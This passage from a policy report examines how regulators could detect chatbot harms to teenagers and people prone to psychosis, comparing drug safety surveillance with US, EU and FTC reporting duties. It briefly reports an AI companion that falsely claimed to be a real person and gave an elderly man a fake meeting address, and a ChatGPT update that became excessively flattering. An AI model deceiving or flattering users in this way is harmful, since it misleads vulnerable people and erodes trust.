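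Changes over time will be just as hard to interpret. If a company's total rises from 10,000 notices to 12,000, notices to teenagers may have doubled from 2,000 to 4,000, the company may have gained 20% more users of every age, or its classifier may have improved. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but, as Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore comply while counting differently.

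The reports will also be slow. The first will cover 2026, so if a problem began that January, the state would receive data on it about 18 months later, as part of a total.

The companies behind some of the most popular chatbots may not have to report at all, because the law has a long list of exemptions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites analyses suggesting that these exemptions could exclude mainstream providers. One exemption covers bots used only as productivity tools. It is hard to apply to ChatGPT, but a company could still argue that it applies.

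Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed more child-safety laws on 10 September, including limits on chatbot sessions. SB 1119, a children's safety bill that the state Assembly passed on 31 August, amends SB 243's section on safety protocols but does not change its list of reporting fields, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes yearly independent audits of operators and reporting by the Attorney General. Auditors could become the first outsiders to see harm broken down by age, but only if they examine what happened to users as well as the company's compliance.

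### Other American laws and bills

Two state laws require AI companies to report incidents quickly, but they concern catastrophes. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 teenagers in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would exceed 50 but would not count as a single incident of this kind. New York's law also focuses on large disasters, so neither law would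 normally require companies to report these deaths.

According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws in 2026 by the end of July, out of 34 where legislators had proposed about 100 bills. Most of the laws set rules for how chatbots behave. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) examined 12 of them and found that all required reminders that the user is talking to an AI and protocols for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

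Some laws also require reports. Oregon's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires annual filings, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* says the bill required companies to report to the Oregon Health Authority each year on crisis referrals. If a company's referrals rose, the health authority would have the same difficulty as California's office in working out why.

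JCOTS recommends a broader system for Virginia. Companies would report adverse incidents, including inappropriate replies to people in crisis, to the state's health agencies and file a yearly report on users' complaints. Local mental health services would separately collect data on crises associated with digital harms. Unlike California's law, this would give the state information about outcomes that companies cannot see. However, the proposal does not specify that any of these reports should include age.

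No federal law requires companies to report when chatbots harm minors, and none of the four main bills that JCOTS describes would require it. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions. The CHATBOT Act would stop companies from advertising chatbots as licensed professionals. The KIDS Act, which has passed the House, would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

The SAFE BOTs Act comes closest to surveillance. It would order a four-year study of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health. Such a study could follow young people over time, including those who were never harmed, whom incident reports leave out. But a study that began in 2027 would end in 2031, and companies now replace their models within months. The bill would also block state laws on the matters it covers. Those matters might include crisis protocols, and California plans to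 count how often these are used.

### The FTC's questions about age

The FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (now SpaceXAI), using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to respond. The order covered the period from January 2022, except for some questions that had no date limit.

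The order requires much of the data an analyst would need to compare teenagers with adults. Each company must report how many monthly users it has in each age group, and how many complaints it received about the chatbot's outputs by month, topic and age group. For every output the company has associated with a negative effect, it must give the date, the type of effect and the affected user's age group. The FTC could therefore calculate a rate of harmful outputs for each age group, which nobody could do from California's yearly total. Each company must also submit its research on possible harms.

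The order also requires the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of users' daily time on the chatbot. These would show more about heavy users than the average OpenAI published for teenagers, which was under 15 minutes a day.

The order's age groups are broad: under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 and over, plus any other ranges under 25 that the company already uses. A risk specific to 14-year-olds would be averaged with the risk to 17-year-olds unless the company had chosen to separate them. Older people are grouped with everyone else aged 25 and over. In *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the agency to look at older adults too. They described Mr Wongbandue, who had trouble focusing after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a fake address where they could meet. The order has no category for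 people with a history of psychosis or another mental illness, although a company's internal research might cover them.

A more basic limitation is that the question about harmful outputs covers only those the company has already linked to a negative effect. A company that screened millions of conversations could have thousands to report, while one that never looked for them could truthfully report none. The FTC also asks how each company monitors its chatbot, so FTC staff should be able to recognise this problem, but readers of a summary may not.

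The order allows the FTC to publish confidential business information only in aggregated or anonymous form. If the agency combines data from all seven companies, a serious problem at a smaller company could be hard to see, just as an average over all users can hide harm to a small group.

Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that the companies were cooperating and had begun to send data. He expected to publish the report "sometime next year", although these studies usually take about five years. He hopes it will help legislators, who have had to rely on anecdotes and a few prominent cases, and he wants to understand the market before he takes companies to court. If the report appears in 2027, the companies will have largely replaced the chatbots it describes.

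The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency confirmed the investigation in September but declined to give details, so it is unclear whether it concerns teenagers.

The table compares the main reporting duties.

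| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Age or subgroup | Number of users | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not required by the article | No | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 15 days, or 10 for a death, under the code | Affected group, under the code | No | Not required |
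| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; the report is yearly | From 1 July 2027 | No | No | Yes, by company |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | A critical safety incident | 15 days | No | No | Anonymised yearly summary |
| FTC order | Seven named companies | A single order | 45 days | Four age groups or more | Yes, monthly | Aggregated or anonymous if confidential |

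### Arguments over wider duties

One objection to requiring more reporting is cost. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The laws already differ on matters as simple as reminders. MultiState reports that Colorado requires one every three hours for all users, while Washington requires one every hour for minors.

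A patchwork of state rules would also make the data worse. If one state asked for figures on under-16s and another on under-18s, nobody could add them together. A single form with fixed age bands would solve this and cost companies less than 16 different forms, so the problem is a weak argument against reporting. Ambrose herself favours transparency and targeted safeguards. Small companies could be exempt, but a limit based on total users might exempt a small companion app whose users are nearly all teenagers. A limit based on the number of teenage users would avoid this.

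Privacy is a harder problem, because somebody has to work out which users are teenagers and which conversations contain signs of suicidal thoughts. JCOTS notes that age checks may lead companies to collect more data on minors. A reporting law could limit the intrusion by relying on the age estimates that companies already make and requiring them to publish the error rates. Some intrusion would remain, because measuring those error rates means checking some users' real ages and having people read some very private conversations. The published table of harms by age group need not identify anyone, and regulators can suppress very small counts, as the Danish researchers did with any number below five.

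Critics can also object that companies would file too many reports. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent. One report per person per week would come to about 62 million a year, about 35 times as many as the EU's drug database received in 2025. No agency could read them all, and most would describe distress that the chatbot did not cause. Regulators could instead ask for totals for common events and individual reports only for deaths, hospital admissions and similarly serious outcomes. Somebody would still have to read the individual reports, and JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law and that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce one.

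The strongest objection to reporting duties is that they can discourage companies from looking for harm. If a duty begins when a company becomes aware of an incident, the company can avoid the duty by not looking. A company that does look creates evidence that plaintiffs may use against it. American drug rules reduce this problem slightly by letting a manufacturer state that its report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, but patients can still sue.

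A better rule would require every large chatbot company to examine random samples of teenagers' and adults' conversations each quarter, using the same definitions for both groups, and to report the results whether or not it found a problem. If the sample included 100,000 teenage users and they showed signs of suicidal planning at OpenAI's overall rate of 0.15%, the company would expect to find about 150 such users. That is enough to tell whether the teenagers' rate is twice the rate in an equally large sample of adults.

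Those 150 teenagers are too few for a reliable comparison of how well the chatbot responded. If 5% of the replies to them were poor, that would be only seven or eight replies, and a rate twice as high as the adults' could easily be due to chance. The company would have to search for more conversations of this kind and review them separately. That would cost more and expose more private messages to reviewers, so a regulator would have to decide how much privacy to give up for a more precise estimate.

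## What the drug and AI cases have in common and where they differ

Regulators found the risks of codeine, antidepressants and COVID-19 vaccines in different ways, but the same few features decided how quickly they found them. Detection was faster when the product stayed the same, someone could measure the dose, and everyone used the same name for the harm. Investigators also needed to know how often the harm happened without the product, who belonged to the subgroup, and how many of its members used the product. Someone also had to recognise the harm and report it. The table shows what investigators had in each case.

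| | Codeine | Anti­depressants | Drug-report databases | COVID-19 vaccines | Chatbots: outside reports | Chatbots: company data | Medical AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Until the next update |
| Measurable dose | Yes, and blood levels | Yes | Sometimes recorded | Yes | Rarely recorded | Messages and hours | One reading per scan |
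| Coded event | Yes | Only after experts recoded it | Yes | Yes | No | Company's own categories | Injuries, but seldom wrong readings |
| Background rate | Very low | From placebo groups | Replaced by other drugs' reports | Known by age and sex | Unknown for users | Unknown for users | Not needed if the right answer is known |
| Recorded subgroup | Age, seldom genotype | Age | Age, often missing | Age and sex | Age, sometimes | Estimated age | Age, in hospital records |
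| Denominator | Partial | Trial participants | None | Doses by age and sex | None | Known, but not published by age | Known to each hospital |
| Who recognised the harm | Doctors with laboratory tests | Regulators rereading trials | Doctors, patients, companies | Doctors | Relatives, users, journalists | Classifiers | Clinicians who checked the reading |

Only the vaccine investigators had nearly everything they needed. In the other two cases that ended in a warning, a very low background rate and blood tests made up for what was missing on codeine, and randomised comparison groups did so for antidepressants.

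Chatbots lack all of these substitutes. Medical AI devices are closer to the drug cases, because hospitals can often check a reading.

A chatbot company knows more about its users' exposure than any drug regulator knows about patients' exposure, but much less about what happens to users afterwards. The company has every message and the time it was sent, whereas a pharmacy record shows that a family collected a bottle of codeine but not how much the child swallowed.

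The dose is also harder to define for a chatbot than for a drug, because two teenagers who each spend an hour a day on the same chatbot may read completely different things. Conversation length does seem to matter. Morrin (2026) notes in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In a test OpenAI published in October 2025, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

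The replies that users get from an AI model also depend on how the users are feeling. A user who is becoming deluded writes different messages and so gets different replies, which may deepen the delusion, whereas a dose of codeine does not become stronger because a child's breathing has slowed. Confounding by indication can therefore arise again with each message, and an analyst needs to know the order of the messages to separate cause from effect.

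### What a surveillance system would need

To detect harm to a small group of chatbot users, a surveillance system would need at least the following:

- A shared vocabulary of harms. Families, clinicians and companies should define a harm in the same way and follow the same rule for counting it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs, or that affects many people, is one incident or many. This can change a trend completely. For *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, researchers searched a monitor of AI incidents in the news run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They found eight entries about chatbots and self-harm in the United States for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for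 2024 and three for 2025.
- The model version and length of use in every report. Codeine was the same substance in 2012 as in 1969, but "ChatGPT" is the name of a series of different models. The European Commission's template for incident reports asks for the software version. A user seldom knows it, so the app should attach it automatically. The report should also say how many months the person had used the chatbot, for how many hours in the previous week, and how long the conversation was.
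- Age bands and other risk features. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template focuses on users, while the OECD's framework asks whether groups such as children were affected. "Children" is too broad a category, so a form could use narrow bands and add optional questions about earlier psychosis, self-harm or eating disorders. It should also make clear whose age it wants, since a parent may be filling it in.
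- User counts for the same subgroups. Companies would supply these by age band, along with the error rates of their age estimates. The number of users prone to psychosis would have to come from surveys of psychiatric patients.
- Links to health outcomes. Investigators need to know which consenting users later went into hospital, harmed themselves or died, and they need the same information about users who came to no harm.
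- An independent body with staff and powers. It would need clinicians to read the reports, and the authority to demand a company's logs and order changes to a product. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and clinicians report side effects of medicines. It also observes that only regulators can make such surveillance mandatory.

The last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. They recommend starting with a narrow duty on developers to report severe events and letting everyone else report voluntarily. This would keep the number of reports manageable, and the FDA's Sentinel system also began with a narrow range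 of events. However, a narrow duty would leave out harms that are mild in each person but widespread in a subgroup, so detecting them would depend on voluntary reports.

Gailmard and colleagues also consider legal protection for those who report. American pilots who report safety problems to NASA's confidential system get some immunity from the aviation regulator's penalties. A similar rule could make AI companies more willing to look for harm, but it could also deprive a bereaved family of evidence. One compromise would bar plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them obtain the underlying conversations.

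Existing tools do not fill these gaps. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a standard way for researchers and users to report flaws in AI systems to the parties affected, but it does not format the reports for any regulator.

### Pooling reports from users

Users sometimes notice a problem before the company does. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, people posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, updated in June 2026, Jessica Dai and three colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads about "spiritual delusions" linked to ChatGPT. Those threads described severe mental health crises, some of which had lasted weeks, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. Reports of harm to a few isolated people spread less easily online than examples of the flattery, which affected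 nearly everyone and was easy to joke about.

Dai and her colleagues propose a formal reporting system in which anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. Relatives could be allowed to report too. An administrator would pool the reports over time, and act if they showed certain patterns. The administrator could analyse the reports with the sequential test that the researchers applied to myocarditis. Collections of news stories about AI, by contrast, cover many products and seldom lead to any particular action.

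Some evidence suggests that such reports would add to what companies find on their own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors. Those incidents were technical faults, though, and a person with a delusion is less likely to report it than an engineer is to report a server failure.

Incentives are a more serious difficulty. A company that runs the reporting system can fix its own model, but it may define the problem narrowly or keep the results to itself. An outside group has less reason to hide results but may run out of money, as has happened to many independent auditors. People may also find reporting too much trouble, or send false reports to damage a company they dislike.

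Paying people for good reports might help, but the 2025 workshop version of *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* treats how to design such rewards as an open question. Badly designed rewards could hide the harm by attracting false reports. Suppose a chatbot with a million users harms 200 people, 80 of whom belong to a group that makes up 10% of users. If half of those harmed send reports, 40 of the 100 reports come from the group, four times its share of users. Now suppose a reward leads one in 2,000 of the other users to send a false report, and 10% of these roughly 500 false reports come from the group. The group would then account for about 90 of 600 reports, or 15%. That is only 1.5 times its share of users, so a test with a threshold of 2 would probably never flag it.

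Rewarding only verified reports would avoid most of this, but someone would have to verify them. Attaching the conversation to each report would make that easier but would reduce privacy.

### Comparing each age with its own baseline

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers test AI as if every user were a typical adult. They divide life into six stages, from early childhood (0 to 7) to later adulthood (65 and over), and list five features that affect how an AI's behaviour turns into harm:

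- how well the person understands what the AI is
- how easily the person can stop using it
- whether the person is still learning, or trying to keep, a skill that the AI performs for them
- how much damage the person can do by acting on its mistakes
- how likely it is to replace human company.

Independent evaluators would test each stage separately and monitor it after release against its own baseline. As with stratification, the reason is that an average over all users can hide differences between groups. For example, a sudden rise in session length might show that adults find a product useful and that adolescents are becoming dependent on it. The proposal would also let a single severe case trigger an investigation, which makes sense because a few well-documented cases were enough to reveal codeine's risk.

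Williams and Scurrell also suggest a simple measure of coverage. A regulator would check whether each combination of stage and risk has a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. The share with all three would show how much of the population the monitoring covers, but not whether the tests are any good. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has validated the five features as measurements.

The baselines will also make dependence look normal if evaluators first measure 14-year-olds' use after a chatbot has made many of them dependent. Evaluators would do better to collect data before a product's release, or from similar teenagers who do not use it. Comparisons over many years are also difficult, because a 15-year-old in 2036 will have grown up with different technology from a 15-year-old in 2026. The researchers recognise that this makes it hard to separate the effects of age from those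 of generation.

People prone to psychosis can be any age, so age bands alone would not reveal a risk to them. The five features could in principle describe them, since someone who believes a chatbot is conscious has misunderstood what it is. But a company would have to infer this misunderstanding from conversations, perhaps after the harm had begun.

### Judging which phase a harm has reached

Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the way these agencies describe epidemics and assigns each type of AI harm to one of six phases. A harm might move through them in this order: no recorded cases, rare cases, rapid spread, common without effective controls, common but controlled, and rare again. Each phase would call for a different response, from watching for early cases to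 audits and mandatory reporting. The method tries to correct the counts for reporting delays, growth in use and media attention.

The researchers tested this on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report every collision and the distance their cars drive. They assigned phases once using news-based reports from the AI Incident Database and again using the official collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. With the news-based data, the method also missed three of the five shifts it found in the official record.

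This is strong evidence against using news reports alone to judge how a harm is developing. It probably applies even more to chatbots, since delusions, unlike car crashes, usually happen in private. Dividing the data by age would make trends even harder to judge, because the database contained only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the statistics as one input. To demonstrate this, they identified the main changes in the risk from self-driving cars in California using only the news-based reports and their own knowledge of the industry. This is a weak test because they had already analysed the official data. A better test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the official data or its analysis.

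Their work on deepfakes (realistic faked images, audio and video) shows why the power to act matters. Reported incidents fell relative to the expected level after TikTok introduced a policy against deepfakes in 2020, but later international agreements had no such effect. The researchers think this is because a platform can control what its users post, while nobody can recall software that thousands of anonymous people have copied. Most people use chatbots through a company that could change them, so a regulator could order that company to act. If someone runs a chatbot on a home computer, the regulator would have no company to give orders to, and no company would have logs of the conversations.

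### Linking donated conversations to health records

Morrin proposes combining information about who was ill, as in the Danish records, with what chatbots had written, as in the donated chat logs. Clinicians would file short reports of episodes in which they suspect a chatbot played a part, and ask patients to donate their conversations. With consent, researchers would link these to hospital admissions, compulsory treatment, changes in medication and self-harm.

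The link is necessary because a transcript does not reliably show someone's mental state. A calm person and a person in crisis can write similar things, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Researchers could also ask volunteers how certain they feel about a belief before and after a conversation, and how well they slept that night.

To move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes", the clinic would also have to ask its other patients about chatbots and invite some of the users who stayed well to donate. In a related request, Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases as well as confirmed harm. The borderline cases would help supply the comparison group that their study lacked.

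Consent creates its own bias. Patients who have a psychotic relapse may well be less willing to donate their conversations, since some will be suspicious of researchers or too ill to consent. Suppose 5,000 of a clinic's patients use chatbots and 100 of them, or 2%, relapse in a year. If 40% of the patients who stay well donate but only 20% of those who relapse do, the clinic will receive conversations from 1,960 patients who stayed well and 20 who relapsed. The relapse rate among donors would be about 1%, half the true rate. The clinic knows how many of its patients relapsed, so it can measure this gap and correct for it, but a company that asked its own users to donate could not. Requiring a parent's consent would also exclude many teenagers.

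### Where such a system would still fail

Even with all of this in place, a company might replace the model before anyone confirms the harm. Suppose a test needs 60 reports from younger teenagers and ten arrive each month. If the company releases a new model every three months, only 30 will arrive for each version. Combining the reports for two versions would provide enough, but if the group is overrepresented threefold in reports about one version and not overrepresented in reports about the other, the combined figure will be 2, which does not exceed a threshold of 2.

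Better data can solve part of this problem. If reports record the version and companies keep their old models, investigators can rerun the same conversations later. This shows how the model behaved but not how it affected the user. Rapid change also helps, because a company can withdraw an update for everyone in a day. A regulator could therefore ask for a temporary withdrawal on weaker evidence than it would need to restrict a drug. The regulator would still have to consider users who depend on the chatbot. Morrin cites evidence from psychotherapy and crisis lines that ending support abruptly can do harm.

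Comparisons will also get harder as more people use AI, because there will be fewer non-users. Teenagers who avoid chatbots altogether may soon be unusual in other ways, such as having very strict parents. The vaccine investigators could use people vaccinated a few weeks earlier as a comparison group, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day is never weeks past their last exposure.

Experiments could solve this, but more records would not. A company can release an update to a random half of its users two weeks early and compare signs of distress among teenagers in the two halves. Few drug companies could do this after a product goes on sale. The comparison would show whether the new version is worse than the old one, but it would show no difference if both are equally harmful. To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers would have to persuade a random group of volunteers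 to stop using it for a while.

Slow and diffuse harms are even harder to detect. Suppose chatbots raise the share of teenagers who are lonely from 20% to 21%. Among five million teenagers, that is 50,000 more who are lonely, but none of them could know that a chatbot was the reason, so no reporting system would count them. A study would need about 26,000 users and 26,000 similar non-users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large surveys that follow teenagers over several years could in principle detect it, but by the time they finished, the chatbots would have changed and there might not be enough non-users.

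A statistical test cannot find a group defined by something nobody recorded. The sequential test can search any combination of features in the reports, but a search by age and sex would never have found the genetic risk from codeine, which doctors discovered by studying a few patients in detail. Similarly, a chatbot might be most dangerous to people who have just lost a relative or started a stimulant, which reports might not record. Reports should therefore include a free-text account, and the body that receives them should investigate some cases closely even when the statistics look ordinary.

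Recording more features creates more groups to test. Ten yes-or-no features give about 59,000 possible groups, because each group can be defined by a yes, a no or either answer on each feature. If the chatbot harmed nobody and an analyst tested every group at the usual 5% level, nearly 3,000 of the tests would produce false alarms.

The correction that Dai and colleagues use prevents most of these false alarms and requires a modest number of additional reports. In the earlier example of a group that makes up 10% of users and sends half the reports, the betting test would need about 115 reports, compared with about 50 when there are 29 groups. However, the correction protects only against false alarms caused by chance, not those caused by publicity that leads one group to report more readily. The smallest groups may also never send enough reports to trigger an alarm. If half of all users have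 each of the ten features and the features are unrelated, a group defined by all ten contains about one user in 1,000.

Collecting more data would make the privacy problem worse. A company's list of users prone to psychosis could leak, or a court could order the company to hand it over. People who fear being on such a list may stop telling the chatbot or their doctor about their symptoms, which would make them less safe and the data less complete. Removing names is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised or aggregated data. For privacy reasons, Morrin and colleagues did not publish the written accounts in their study of 185 people, and they require a formal agreement from anyone who wants the coded data.

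A health service could keep the diagnoses, the company could keep the conversations, and an independent body could link them for consenting patients in a secure research environment. The company would then not need to hold a list of vulnerable users, but small numbers would still limit what the independent body could publish. If 20,000 people took part and 2% were prone to psychosis, that group would have 400 people. A harm that affected 1% of them would produce four cases, one fewer than the smallest number the Danish researchers were allowed to report. Recruiting more patients through psychiatric clinics in several countries would raise the number, but more organisations would then hold records of who is vulnerable.
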